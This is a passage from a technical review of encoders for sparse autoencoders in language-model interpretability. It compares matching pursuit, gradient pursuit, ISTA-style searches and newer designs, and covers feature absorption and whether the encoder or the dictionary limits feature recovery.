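Suppose features j and i from the example are both present, with strengths 5 and 1. Their dot products with the activation are 5.3 and 2.5. A tied TopK encoder with k = 2 returns these two numbers, so it finds the right features but gets both strengths wrong. Matching pursuit first picks feature j with strength 5.3, then uses the remaining error to compute a strength of 0.91 for feature i. This is closer to the true value of 1, but matching pursuit does not correct the 5.3.

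Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) recalculates the strengths of all chosen features by least squares after each choice, which gives exactly 5 and 1 in this example. But it has to solve a system of equations in every round. The usual methods for this are slow on the processors that run language models, because those processors are best at large matrix multiplications.

Gradient pursuit replaces the exact solution with one gradient step on the strengths of the chosen features. The gradient needs no extra computation, because it consists of dot products the algorithm has just used to choose a feature. Let g hold these dot products for the chosen features and zero for the others, let r be the remaining error, and let c = D̂g. The step size that reduces the error most is (c·r)/(c·c). If strengths must be non-negative, the algorithm then sets negative ones to zero.

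### Replacing only the encoder

In *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, Lewis Smith (2024) of Google DeepMind replaced the encoders of SAEs with gradient pursuit and left the dictionaries unchanged. His main aim was to judge the dictionaries separately from the encoders that came with them. He called the method inference-time optimisation, and O'Neill and colleagues later tested it on synthetic data.

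The main experiment used a single-layer language model. Smith replaced the model's activations with reconstructions and measured how much of its predictive performance it kept. At the same L0, gradient pursuit generally preserved much more of this performance than the original encoders. It performed very poorly with a random dictionary of the same size, so a strong search could not make up for a bad dictionary.

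The best dictionary came from an SAE with an L0 of 99. It did better than dictionaries from sparser SAEs even when gradient pursuit used far fewer features per input. Lewis Smith got a similar result from a simpler test, in which he kept the trained encoder but only its k largest strengths. With 20 active features, an SAE trained to use about 100 preserved more of the model's performance than one trained to use 20. Some of the benefit of changing the code after training therefore doesn't require a search.

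For one interpretable feature, Smith also compared the strengths from gradient pursuit with those from the encoder. The two agreed closely when the feature was strongly active but were barely correlated when it was weakly active. He did not know whether the weak activations were noise or the two methods detected faint but real features differently. When he inspected a few features by hand, he saw no obvious difference in interpretability.

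The comparison at equal L0 probably overstates the advantage of gradient pursuit. Smith noted that SAEs often give many features tiny strengths, which raise L0 but contribute little to the reconstruction. He also used the older kind of SAE, trained with a penalty on the sum of strengths, so some of the improvement may come from removing shrinkage.

Engels, Logan Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, repeated the test on stronger SAEs. They used SAEs with several dictionary sizes from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of JumpReLU SAEs. All were from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and had an L0 of about 60. Gradient pursuit reduced the unexplained variance by 3–5% while using exactly as many features on each token as the original encoder.

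Engels and colleagues also asked what kind of error it removed. They fitted a linear map from the activation x to the SAE's error x − x̂. The linear error is the part this map predicts, and the nonlinear error is the rest. For example, if an otherwise perfect reconstruction were 10% too small, the error would be 0.1x, which is entirely linear. Features missing from the dictionary can also produce linear error. The linear error shrinks in larger SAEs, while the nonlinear error stays roughly constant at a given sparsity.

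Gradient pursuit hardly changed the nonlinear error, but it should have reduced it if the encoder's mistakes caused much of that error. Engels and colleagues suspect that gradient pursuit mostly fixed easy errors such as shrinkage. They found that Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations, but this alone doesn't prove shrinkage, because even the best possible reconstruction is shorter than the activation when it leaves something out. If it leaves 19% of the activation's squared length unexplained, it is exactly 10% shorter.

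The nonlinear error may therefore come from the dictionary, or from structure in the activations that no sparse sum of directions can capture. Gradient pursuit is greedy and can't remove a badly chosen feature to make room for another, so a better search could still lower this error. But the small gain fits the synthetic experiments of Barin-Pacela and colleagues, where running FISTA on frozen SAE dictionaries did not consistently improve results.

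### Wrong strengths or wrong features

An encoder can choose the right features but give them the wrong strengths, or it can choose the wrong features. A single least-squares calculation corrects the strengths, but choosing better features generally requires looking at the remaining error. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, a July 2026 paper, includes an experiment that partly separates the two problems.

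The SAE has a tied TopK encoder and represents the 512-dimensional activations of Pythia-70M with 4,096 features, using 64 on each token. The experiment froze the dictionary and replaced this encoder with versions of OMP that add several features at once. Each dictionary direction has only seven nonzero entries, which makes the search much faster. The fastest version picks all 64 features in a single round, so no choice depends on a remaining error, and then fits their strengths by least squares.

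| Method | Features added per round | Relative error | Time compared with the encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained encoder | – | 0.570 | 1 |
| OMP, 1 round | 64 | 0.546 | 2.6 |
| OMP, 2 rounds | 32 | 0.513 | 4.4 |
| OMP, 4 rounds | 16 | 0.489 | 8.4 |
| OMP, 16 rounds | 4 | 0.465 | 33 |
| OMP, 64 rounds | 1 | 0.458 | 135 |

Relative error is the length of the error divided by the length of the activation. The full search lowers it by 0.112. A single round lowers it by 0.024, about a fifth of that, which *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* attributes to better strengths. The rest of the reduction appears only when the search can choose features based on what the earlier ones left unexplained. Four rounds are enough to achieve about two-thirds of it.

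The split is approximate. The single round ignores the encoder's learned bias, so only about 82% of the features it selects are ones the encoder would choose, and some of the 0.024 could come from the other 18%. Fitting new strengths to the encoder's own selection would be a cleaner test. In the later rounds, better strengths also lead to better choices of features, so the two effects are not independent. "Wrong" means only that another set of features reconstructs the activation better, and the encoder's features may still have been part of the language model's computation.

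Full OMP also helped an ordinary SAE of the same size, lowering its relative error from 0.365 to 0.279. The squared error fell by 42%, far more than the 3–5% Engels and colleagues found. Several differences between the experiments could explain this:

- **Training.** The SAEs on Pythia-70M trained on only 200,000 tokens, whereas Google DeepMind used billions for Gemma Scope. A poorly trained encoder leaves more for a search to correct.
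- **Crowding.** Using 64 features in 512 dimensions causes much more interference than using about 60 in the 3,584 dimensions of Gemma 2 9B. For random directions, the typical interference is √(64/512) ≈ 0.35 of a feature's strength in one case and √(60/3,584) ≈ 0.13 in the other.
- **Search method.** OMP solves for the strengths exactly and allows negative ones, which gives it more freedom than the non-negative version of gradient pursuit.

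Larger models provide more evidence that crowding matters. On Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-1B, OMP increased the share of the model's performance preserved in the reconstruction. The gain was 0.014 to 0.118 when the dictionary had 16,384 features for 2,048 dimensions, but 0.003 to 0.007 with ordinary dictionaries of 240 or 816 features. The theory predicts this because one linear layer can exactly separate independent directions when there are no more features than dimensions. But the large dictionaries also had mostly-zero directions, so the number of features was not the only difference.

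### The cost of the extra steps

How long an iterative encoder takes to run depends on the number of steps, the work in each step and how much of that work can run in parallel. The following counts are for a dictionary the size of the one O'Neill and colleagues used on GPT-2, with 16,896 features in 768 dimensions and 31 active features. They assume ordinary matrix multiplication that doesn't skip zero entries. The step counts for ISTA and LISTA are only examples.

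| Encoder | Successive steps | Multiplications per activation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 13 million |
| MLP, 8,448 hidden units | 2 layers | 149 million |
| Matching pursuit | 31 | 400 million |
| LISTA | 5 | 1.2 billion |
| Gradient pursuit | 31 | 1.2 billion |
| ISTA | 50 | 1.3 billion |

GPT-2 Small needs roughly 124 million multiplications per token, so a long search can take ten times as much computation as running the model it is meant to explain. An ISTA step multiplies by the dictionary twice, once to reconstruct the activation and once to compare the error with each feature. Gradient pursuit multiplies by it three times, because it also calculates its step size. Skipping the features with zero strength would save much of this work in principle, but Lewis Smith did not do so because hardware usually handles full matrices much more efficiently than sparse ones.

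Running time can be much longer than the counts imply. For the ordinary SAE on Pythia-70M, OMP was almost 11,000 times slower than the encoder on the same graphics processor (207 tokens per second instead of 2.2 million), although its 64 rounds would imply a slowdown of somewhat more than 64 times. Each round can start only after the previous one finishes, and its many small operations leave most of the processor idle. Processing many activations at once helps, but memory limits the number. At 207 tokens per second, the 406 million tokens in the GPT-2 experiment would take about 23 days.

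Dictionaries with few nonzero entries require less computation, since a dot product with a direction that has seven nonzero entries takes seven multiplications instead of 512. Adding features in blocks reduces the number of rounds. Together, these changes kept the slowdowns in the table of OMP results modest. However, limiting directions to seven nonzero entries increased the error, which was 0.458 even after the full search, compared with 0.365 for the ordinary SAE with its trained encoder.

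Iterative encoding can also save computation, because there is no encoder to train. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) builds its dictionary from activations, adding an activation when matching pursuit cannot reconstruct it well from the existing entries. ITDA needs a million tokens to match the performance of SAEs trained on hundreds of millions, which made it practical on models with 70 and 405 billion parameters. When ITDA reconstructions replaced the original activations, Pythia models predicted text about as well as they did with SAE reconstructions or slightly worse, while Gemma 2 predicted text substantially worse than it did with SAE reconstructions.

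### A fast first guess followed by corrections

A search for the code can start from an encoder's guess instead of from zero. Fujita combined a LISTA encoder, which supplies the guess, with a few ISTA steps that correct it. Training adjusts the encoder to improve the corrected code rather than the guess itself.

Fujita compared this hybrid with ISTA, LISTA and a version of FISTA on small images, training each system separately. One learned stage followed by corrections consistently beat one learned stage alone, and most of the improvement came from the first few corrections. Replacing corrections with more learned stages did not reliably work as well. On pictures of clothing, for example, one learned stage and five corrections gave a reconstruction error of 2.71, while five learned stages and one correction gave 2.77. The LISTA encoder alone took about 0.03 milliseconds per image, the hybrid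 with seven corrections took about 0.35, and 100 ISTA steps took several milliseconds.

How well this would work for SAEs is uncertain. The first layer of Fujita's model has 256 features for images of 784 or 1,024 pixels, so it doesn't have the interference that comes from having more features than dimensions. The timings are for one image at a time on a single processor thread, whereas researchers run SAEs on large batches. But the approach would be easy to test on a language model by starting ISTA from a trained SAE's code and recording the error after each step. The results from OMP in two and four rounds suggest that a few corrections could capture much of the gain on language models too.

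Vafaii and colleagues go further and treat inference as a dynamical process. Their method, BeFOND, has no trained encoder and treats every feature as either on or off. It keeps a running estimate rᵢ of the probability that feature i is on, and stores it as uᵢ = log(rᵢ/(1 − rᵢ)), which can take any value. If the noise has variance one in every dimension, the estimate changes according to

duᵢ/dt = dᵢ·x − Σⱼ≠ᵢ(dᵢ·dⱼ)rⱼ − ½‖dᵢ‖² − β(uᵢ − uᵢ⁰)

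The first term is the evidence for feature i, and the sum subtracts the part of that evidence that other features probably account for. The third term raises the evidence required for features with long directions, and the last term pulls the estimate back towards uᵢ⁰, its value before the encoder receives the activation. The encoder follows this equation in discrete steps, using ten in the tests on a language model.

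The sum makes the same kind of correction as the matrix A in LISTA, but weights each feature's influence by how likely it is to be on. Statisticians call this explaining away. Wet grass could mean rain or a sprinkler, but if the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely. Vafaii and colleagues prove that when a feature's direction partly overlaps with another's, no function of a single dot product can give the exact probability that the feature is on. In their synthetic tests, removing the interactions between features made the learned dictionary worse, and the harm grew with the amount of overlap.

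They also trained BeFOND with 524,288 features on 50 million tokens of activations from Gemma-2-2B. Classifiers using a single BeFOND feature averaged 0.789 accuracy across 113 tasks, compared with 0.774 for the best single-layer SAE trained on the same number of tokens. On a test of changing one attribute of an entity without changing the others, BeFOND scored 0.827 and the best single-layer SAE scored 0.748.

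Iterative inference alone does not explain these gains. A second iterative method in the same comparison ran 20 steps per input but learned its dictionary with a standard optimiser, and it scored only 0.751 and 0.685, below the single-layer SAEs. BeFOND also changes how the dictionary is learned, to compensate for the weaker training signal that rare features receive. It matched Gemma Scope's accuracy on the single-feature tasks after about 6 million tokens, whereas the Gemma Scope SAE had trained on 8 billion. But it needs more computation per token, which Vafaii and colleagues list as a limitation. At this dictionary size, ten steps take about 24 billion multiplications per token with full matrices, roughly nine times as many as running Gemma-2-2B itself.

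## Correlated, nested and not linearly separable features

Most of the theory assumes that features occur independently and that a threshold along one direction is enough to detect each one. Real features often break these assumptions. "Dog" implies "animal", for example, and related words may have strongly overlapping directions. A standard encoder should do worst in such cases, because it detects each feature with one dot product and scores all features at once. In small experiments, other encoders handle these features better. With nested features, however, part of the problem comes from the reward for sparsity in training, which a stronger encoder doesn't remove.

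### Concepts that no half-space can isolate

A ReLU or JumpReLU feature fires wherever wᵢ·x is above a threshold. This region is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose activations lie along a line in three clusters, at 0, 2 and 4, and each cluster is a separate concept. A half-space of a line is everything to one side of a point, so a feature that fires on the middle cluster also fires on at least one of the others. Two hidden units are enough to separate the middle cluster, because the score 1 − ReLU(x − 2) − ReLU(2 − x) is 1 there and −1 at the other two.

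In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue that each SAE encoder suits only concepts of a certain shape. They describe the encoder as a linear map that produces a vector of scores, followed by a projection that replaces this vector with the closest one in a permitted set. For ReLU, the set contains all vectors without negative entries, so the scores (3, −1, 2) become (3, 0, 2). TopK also limits the number of nonzero entries, so with k = 1 the same scores become (3, 0, 0).

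The permitted set determines where a feature can fire. ReLU and JumpReLU features can capture a concept only if a flat boundary separates it from the rest. TopK requires concepts to differ in direction, because doubling an activation doubles every score (ignoring biases) and leaves the ranking unchanged. TopK also gives every concept the same number of active features, even if one concept varies along a single direction and another along fifty. Hindupur and colleagues cite evidence that real concepts violate both requirements. For example, language models represent the days of the week on a circle in a plane, and some features depend on the length of the activation.

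They designed an SAE called SpaDE (sparsemax distance encoder) for such concepts. Each feature has a prototype wᵢ, which is a point in activation space, and its score is higher the closer the activation is to that point:

vᵢ = −γ‖x − wᵢ‖²

f(x) = sparsemax(v)

Here γ is a scaling factor. Sparsemax subtracts the same amount from every score and sets negative results to zero, choosing the amount so that the remaining strengths sum to one. The number of active features can vary between inputs. With γ = 1 and prototypes at 0, 2 and 4, the middle feature fires only between 0.75 and 3.25.

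Hindupur and colleagues first compared four SAEs on clusters in two dimensions, some of which no flat boundary could isolate. The best ReLU and JumpReLU features identified members of a linearly separable cluster with an F1 of 1, but never exceeded about 0.5 on an inseparable one. TopK did rather poorly on both, while SpaDE scored 1 on both. A second experiment used five concepts in 128 dimensions that varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 directions. TopK explained 80% of a concept's variance only when k was larger than the concept's number of directions, whereas the other three SAEs adjusted the number of active features to the concept.

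The advantage also appeared in trained networks. In two-layer transformers trained on an artificial grammar, SpaDE's best features matched parts of speech with an F1 of 1, while ReLU and JumpReLU features scored lower. On DINOv2, a vision model, SpaDE had the best single feature for each of the ten image classes tested and reached an F1 of 1 on four of them, including tench (a fish) and French horn.

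These results are not evidence for a deeper encoder. Expanding the squared distance gives ‖x‖² − 2wᵢ·x + ‖wᵢ‖². The term ‖x‖² is the same for every feature, and sparsemax ignores anything added equally to all scores. SpaDE therefore gives the same code as sparsemax applied to

2γwᵢ·x − γ‖wᵢ‖²

which is one dot product plus a constant, exactly as in a standard encoder. The gain must come from how SpaDE compares the finished scores and from how it trains. A TopK encoder with k = 1 and suitable biases would also pick the nearest prototype, and could isolate the middle cluster in the example.

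It is also unclear whether SpaDE would work under superposition. Its strengths always sum to one, so it describes an activation as a mixture of prototypes rather than a sum of features with separate strengths. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on mutually exclusive concepts, such as image classes. Their SAEs on DINOv2 had 200 features for 768 dimensions, which avoided the crowding that makes a standard encoder inexact. They did not include an MLP encoder in the comparison, although the example with two hidden units suggests that one could isolate such clusters.

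### Matching pursuit as a trained encoder

Related concepts can interfere with each other even when a flat boundary would separate them. If the directions for "dog" and "cat" overlap strongly, the presence of "dog" raises the score for "cat". Subtracting the contribution of "dog" before scoring "cat" removes this interference.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* introduces MP-SAE, an SAE built on this principle. MP-SAE uses matching pursuit during training as well as afterwards, so the dictionary adapts to the search. It has no separate encoder matrix, because each round uses the dictionary directions to score the features.

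MP-SAE is designed for hierarchies in which directions at different levels are perpendicular, while directions at the same level may overlap. For example, "animal" would be perpendicular to "dog", but "dog" could overlap with "cat". After each round, the remainder is perpendicular to the direction just chosen, so if MP-SAE picks "animal" first, it then looks for the kind of animal in what is left. The remainder is guaranteed to be perpendicular only to the latest choice, though in practice it was often nearly perpendicular to all earlier choices too.

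The synthetic test had 20 concepts. Eleven were general, and three of those had three specific concepts each. When concepts on the same level overlapped little, ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs mixed the general concepts into the specific ones. A Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size so that the smaller ones must also reconstruct the activation, kept the levels separate but distorted the relations between concepts on the same level. Only MP-SAE recovered both the separation between levels and the relations within them, though it eventually did worse on both as the overlap within levels increased.

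On four vision models, MP-SAE explained more variance than the other SAEs at comparable sparsity. Its dictionary features overlapped more overall, but the ones it selected for any one input overlapped less. Researchers can also change the number of active features after training, because a further encoding round never increases the reconstruction error. TopK SAEs sometimes reconstructed DINOv2 activations less accurately when k was raised above its training value.

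Another experiment used CLIP, a model that places images and captions in the same space. Standard SAEs learned mostly features that fire only on images or only on captions, while many MP-SAE features fired on both. *From Flat to Hierarchical* suggests that MP-SAE first removes what is specific to images or text, which leaves the shared content. But the measure compares only a feature's average activation on images and on captions. A feature that fired on pictures of dogs and captions about cars would count as shared, so the result doesn't establish that these features mean the same thing in both.

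Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a smaller test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With 1,000 features and ten rounds, MP-SAE tended to pick something like a whole digit first and add pen strokes later. They read this order as a sign of hierarchy. The algorithm could cause some of it, because picking the largest dot product first favours coarse features on almost any data. Training MP-SAE on data without a hierarchy would show how much the algorithm contributes.

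### The first coefficient stays wrong

The earlier example, in which matching pursuit estimated a strength of 5 as 5.3 and never corrected it, is one case of a general flaw. Take x = α₁d₁ + α₂d₂, where d₁ and d₂ have length one and a positive dot product ρ. If matching pursuit picks feature 1 first and feature 2 second, their strengths are

first: α₁ + α₂ρ

second: α₂(1 − ρ²)

With α₁ = 2, α₂ = 1 and ρ = 0.6, the estimates are 2.6 and 0.64. The dictionary could reproduce this activation exactly, but an error of length 0.48 remains. To remove it, the encoder would have to lower its estimate for feature 1. However, Costa and colleagues' version always picks the feature with the highest score, and feature 1 now has a score of −0.384. In any remaining rounds, the encoder will instead pick other features that happen to point towards the error, even if they are absent from the activation.

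This may explain why Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that matching pursuit had poor recovery on their synthetic benchmark despite good reconstruction. Each extra feature reduces the error, so reconstruction improves while the code gets worse. Orthogonal matching pursuit does not have this flaw. The problem also disappears when ρ is zero, as it is between levels of the hierarchy that MP-SAE was designed for.

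### Feature splitting and absorption

Nested features also cause a failure unrelated to interference, in which a specific feature fires in place of a general one. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found this in SAEs that Google DeepMind had trained on Gemma-2-2B. One feature seemed to mean "starts with S" and identified such words with an F1 of 0.81. Yet it did not fire on "short", even though the model could spell the word. A feature for the word "short" fired instead.

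The "short" feature carried the information about the first letter in place of the main "starts with S" feature. Its direction contained about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main feature's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Removing the "short" feature sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. Removing it had no significant effect after the researchers took the "starts with S" component out of its direction.

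In feature absorption, a general feature stops firing on some inputs because a more specific feature has absorbed its direction. *A is for Absorption* found this in every language-model SAE it tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the dictionary size or sparsity did not eliminate it. Absorption makes the general feature unreliable as a detector, because you can't identify the exceptions from its strongest examples. *SAEBench* measures absorption with the same first-letter task and also counts partial cases, in which the general feature still fires but other features supply some of its contribution.

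Chanin and colleagues isolated the cause in a toy model with four features in perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions. They trained an SAE with four dictionary entries, and it recovered all four features when they were independent. They then made feature 1 occur only with feature 0, keeping its rate at 5%. The SAE learned one entry that fires when feature 0 occurs without feature 1, and another whose direction is the sum of the two features' directions.

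The absorbed code has a lower sparsity penalty than the correct code, and both reconstruct the activation perfectly. When both features are present, the correct code has two active features with a total strength of 2. The absorbed code has one, with strength √2 ≈ 1.41 because its column has length one. Since feature 0 is present on 25% of inputs, the two entries together average 0.25 active features per input instead of 0.30.

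Feature splitting is a different effect, in which one feature of a small SAE becomes several in a larger one. Chanin and colleagues found separate features for words starting with uppercase and lowercase "L". This may be harmless, since both features are easy to identify. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) formally models splitting as new features that all keep the old direction but fire on separate parts of the old feature's inputs. In this model, splitting uses more dictionary entries but doesn't change the reconstruction or L0. Absorption also leaves the reconstruction unchanged but lowers L0, so training directly favors it.

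### Whether a stronger encoder relieves absorption

The toy model shows that a weak encoder is not the basic cause of absorption. Its four feature directions are perpendicular in 50 dimensions, so a standard encoder can recover every feature's strength exactly. The same encoder can also carry out absorption exactly. If the encoder row for feature 0 is d₀ − d₁, the score is 1 when feature 0 is present alone and 0 when feature 1 is also present.

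An MLP encoder could absorb general features more thoroughly than a standard encoder, although this is an argument rather than an experimental result. A general feature such as "starts with S" has thousands of specific words under it. To switch it off on each word that has its own feature, a standard encoder would have to subtract thousands of directions from a single row. This would interfere with other inputs, so its absorption is likely to be incomplete. An MLP can switch the general feature off for exactly the right words, and training would favour this because each extra exception means one fewer active feature.

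A better search after training would not help if the dictionary has absorbed the general feature into the specific feature's column. Suppose the columns are d₀ and (d₀ + d₁)/√2, and both features are present with strength 1. The only combination of these columns that gives d₀ + d₁ is √2 times the second, so every exact encoder leaves the general feature inactive. But if the dictionary is still correct and only the encoder has left out the general feature, the reconstruction error contains d₀ and a search will restore the feature.

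*HiPACE* (2026) supports the view that the objective drives absorption, though it uses the term for the opposite loss, in which specific features disappear into a general one. It derives a threshold for the sparsity penalty, above which one shared feature is cheaper than k separate ones:

λ = α²k/(k − 1)

where α is the size of what distinguishes each specific feature from the general one. One way to obtain the formula is to compare costs. Separate features cost λk and leave no error, while a shared feature costs λ and leaves an error of kα². For two features with α = 0.3, the threshold is 0.18. The encoder does not enter into this comparison at all. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* notes a similar conflict, in that the dictionary with the best reconstruction at a fixed sparsity can be one whose entries mix several concepts.

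The 20-concept experiment in *From Flat to Hierarchical* suggests the opposite, because MP-SAE avoided the absorption that affected ReLU and BatchTopK. But matching pursuit would keep using an absorbed column if it had one, since in the example above that column scores √2 and the correct general column only 1. The benefit must therefore arise during training. If the encoder picks the general feature early on, the remainder no longer contains that feature's direction, and the specific feature learns only from what is left. MP-SAE also runs a fixed number of rounds per input, so saving a round has no benefit. The Matryoshka SAE avoided absorption too, using an ordinary encoder and a different loss, so avoiding absorption does not require a stronger encoder.

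*Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduces KronSAE, a more limited change to the encoder in which a feature can fire only when two preliminary units are both active. On Gemma-2-2B, with 8 to 64 active features per input, KronSAE tended to show less absorption than TopK and about as much splitting. This fits the argument that absorption needs a feature to fire on one condition *unless* another holds, because requiring both units to be active makes such exceptions harder to form. KronSAE would then reduce absorption by restricting the encoder rather than strengthening it.

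A direct test would be to train a standard encoder and an MLP encoder on nested synthetic features, with the same sparsity rule and L0, and count how often each general feature fails to fire. No published study appears to have done this.

### Absorption and dead features under a shared encoder

The closest test on language models replaces the encoder after training. It comes from *The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper by Sun, Wang and Hu. They attribute absorption, splitting, dead features and "dense" features (which fire on a large share of inputs) to using one encoder for all inputs. They tracked these faults during training and found that higher sparsity typically made several of them worse.

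The figures here come from an unofficial and apparently machine-written summary of *The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, so they may be wrong. At high sparsity late in training, one standard SAE had 35% dead features and an absorption rate of 0.92. TopK had fewer dense features, but its absorption and splitting tended to rise with sparsity. Gated SAEs had few dead features but very many dense ones. The amortisation gap could shrink while these faults grew, so a code closer to the sparse-coding optimum was not necessarily easier to interpret.

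Sun and colleagues then kept the dictionary and refined each code with a few ISTA steps. They also tested a full search from zero and a new design called LocA-SAE. The splitting column shows how much F1 rises when a classifier may use two features instead of one. The rise is large if a concept has split.

| SAE and encoder | Normalised error | Dead features | Splitting | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
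| Pythia TopK, trained encoder | 1.499 | 31% | 0.053 | 0.225 |
| Pythia TopK, refined code | 0.087 | 2% | 0.036 | 0.134 |
| Pythia, LocA-SAE | 0.427 | 0% | 0.013 | 0.055 |
| Gemma JumpReLU, trained encoder | 0.341 | 10% | 0.032 | 0.923 |
| Gemma JumpReLU, refined code | 0.236 | 9% | 0.001 | 0.000 |

The refined codes were better on every measure, which suggests that some of the apparent absorption comes from the encoder rather than the dictionary. But the Pythia baseline is suspiciously poor. Its normalised error of 1.499 is, under the usual definition, worse than always predicting the mean activation, so almost any correction would help.

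The drop from 0.923 to exactly zero on Gemma also needs an explanation, because a search cannot undo absorption that is already in the dictionary. The JumpReLU threshold may have hidden weak activations of the general features, and refinement may have restored them. Alternatively, because the measure counts cases where the general feature is off and related ones are on, refinement could lower the count by switching off the related features without making the general feature more reliable.

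A longer search did not keep reducing absorption. For a BatchTopK SAE, going from 5 to 50 ISTA steps cut the normalised error from 0.477 to 0.046, but the absorption rate went from 0.110 to 0.121. The remaining absorption therefore does not seem to come from an inaccurate search, which is consistent with it being in the dictionary.

Sun and colleagues propose LocA-SAE as a remedy that avoids the computation searching requires. It starts from a trained SAE and measures how widely the activations that trigger each feature vary in direction. It then sorts the features by this spread into eight groups, each with its own encoder and limit on active features, such as 6, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1. All groups share one decoder, and further training adapts the encoders.

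Every feature in a standard SAE already has its own row of encoder weights, so separate encoders are not necessarily more powerful than a shared one. If each group's encoder is a single layer that computes scores only for its own features, as the summary implies, stacking the eight matrices gives an ordinary encoder matrix. The only lasting change is then that features compete for places within their group instead of across the whole dictionary. LocA-SAE's low absorption would then be evidence for the different sparsity rule or the extra training, rather than for a stronger encoder.

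## Whether the encoder or the dictionary limits recovery

Absorption can leave an SAE with a dictionary that no encoder can use correctly. Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that wrong dictionaries are the main reason SAEs fail to recover features in general. In their synthetic tests, replacing a trained SAE's encoder with a full search hardly helped in most cases, while a method that learned its own dictionary did far better. This is the strongest evidence that a better encoder alone is not enough. But they replaced the encoder only after training, and the encoder used during training helps determine which dictionary the SAE learns.

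### Swapping the encoder and keeping the dictionary

A low MCC between the learned and true codes can occur because the dictionary has the wrong directions or because the encoder activates the wrong features of a good dictionary. To separate these causes, Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained SAEs on synthetic activations and froze the dictionaries. They then computed codes for the same inputs in three ways: with the SAE's own encoder, with FISTA starting from zero, and with FISTA starting from the encoder's code. The two FISTA versions gave the same result after 100 steps, as expected, because both minimise the same loss, which has only one minimum.

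They compared these codes with those of DL-FISTA, a form of sparse coding that learns a dictionary without an SAE. DL-FISTA alternates between using FISTA to find codes for the current dictionary and adjusting the dictionary, with the codes held fixed, to reduce the reconstruction error. As an upper limit, they also ran FISTA with the true dictionary.

The data had 50 to 10,000 features, usually with 10 active at a time and 5,000 training examples. Feature strengths were random numbers between 0 and 1. None were negative, so the ReLU did not limit the SAEs' scores as it did in the synthetic data of O'Neill and colleagues.

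| Dictionary | Encoder | MCC of the codes |
|---|---|---|
| Learned by an SAE | SAE's own | about 0.15–0.4 |
| Learned by an SAE | FISTA | about 0.15–0.4 |
| Learned by DL-FISTA | FISTA | about 0.75–0.95 |
| True | FISTA | at least 0.95 |

The codes are recoverable (last row), but a good search can't recover them from most of the SAEs' dictionaries (second row). With 100 features, DL-FISTA's directions had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 with the true ones, while most SAEs levelled off below that. The lengths of the SAEs' columns were about right, and substituting the true lengths didn't improve the codes, so the error was in the directions.

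### Combinations missing from the training data

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested whether each method could handle familiar features in new combinations. During training, feature 1 appeared only with features from the first half of the list, but in the test it appeared with features from the second half. They then used a simple classifier to predict from the code whether the strength of feature 1 was above 0.5.

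Their analysis of a case with three features in a plane shows why this is difficult for a linear classifier that reads the activation directly. Suppose the directions are 120° apart, and d₁ has length 2 while the other two have length 1. Then d₃ = −½d₁ − d₂. If feature 1 has only ever appeared with feature 2, a linear reader can recover its strength s₁ exactly by ignoring the direction d₂. But when feature 1 appears with feature 3, the same reader returns

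s₁ − ½s₃

For strengths of 0.7 and 0.8, the result is 0.3, and the classifier wrongly labels feature 1 as below 0.5. By their formula, a classifier that is perfect on the training combinations correctly classifies only 75% of new combinations.

A search with a correct dictionary avoids this problem because it computes each code from the dictionary, regardless of which features occurred together before. FISTA with the true dictionary gave an accuracy of about 0.97 on new combinations. With up to 500 features, DL-FISTA reached 0.92, compared with 0.83 for a linear classifier on the activations. The SAEs' codes gave no consistent advantage over the activations.

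In an appendix, Barin-Pacela and colleagues report the paper's only test of an MLP encoder, made by adding a hidden layer of 256 units to an SAE's encoder. They used three features in two dimensions and trained it on features 1 and 2 together and on features 2 and 3 together. The encoder recovered the features' strengths almost perfectly on these pairs, but it was completely wrong on the new pair of 1 and 3, assigning every activation to features it had seen together in training. The paper shows these results in plots and gives no scores for them.

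This shows that a more accurate encoder can still fail on new combinations, but the test is extreme. With the directions in the example above, each pair of features fills its own third of the plane, so the encoder had no training data from the third it was tested on. With thousands of features and many combinations, new inputs would usually be closer to training inputs. The main experiments include no MLP encoder, so they do not show whether one would have learned a better dictionary or generalised better at larger sizes.

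The toy setting also provides evidence that the encoder, not just the dictionary, limits recovery. Even SAEs trained with full supervision failed on the new pair there, although supervision should remove the difficulty of discovering the features.

### Weak baselines and the TopK exception

The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs were poor examples of their kind because they activated too many features. In the smaller experiments, they activated about 90% of all features, so with 100 features and 10 truly active, about 90 were active for a 47-dimensional activation. When the code is this dense, many wrong dictionaries can reconstruct the activations well, so training does little to favor the correct one. At 5,000 features, the two SAEs were sparser, but they still activated about 120 and 300 features per input, which is 12 and 30 times the true number.

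The TopK SAEs activated the correct number of features, and at small sizes their results contradict the main conclusion. With 100 features, the TopK dictionary had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true one, and 90% of its columns were close to correct, but only 49% of the features its encoder activated were truly active. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues started DL-FISTA from this dictionary, the MCC on new combinations was 0.87 before the dictionary changed. In a separate test at the same size, the TopK SAE's own codes levelled off at an MCC of about 0.35–0.45.

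The two figures come from different tests, but the gap between them is large. According to the paper's guide to these measurements, good directions with poor codes indicate a problem with the encoder. So for the one SAE with a suitable sparsity level, replacing the encoder seems to have recovered most of what was missing. Whether this holds for larger dictionaries is less clear. The text states that TopK's advantage in directions disappears at scale, but a figure caption gives a similarity above 0.9 at every size.

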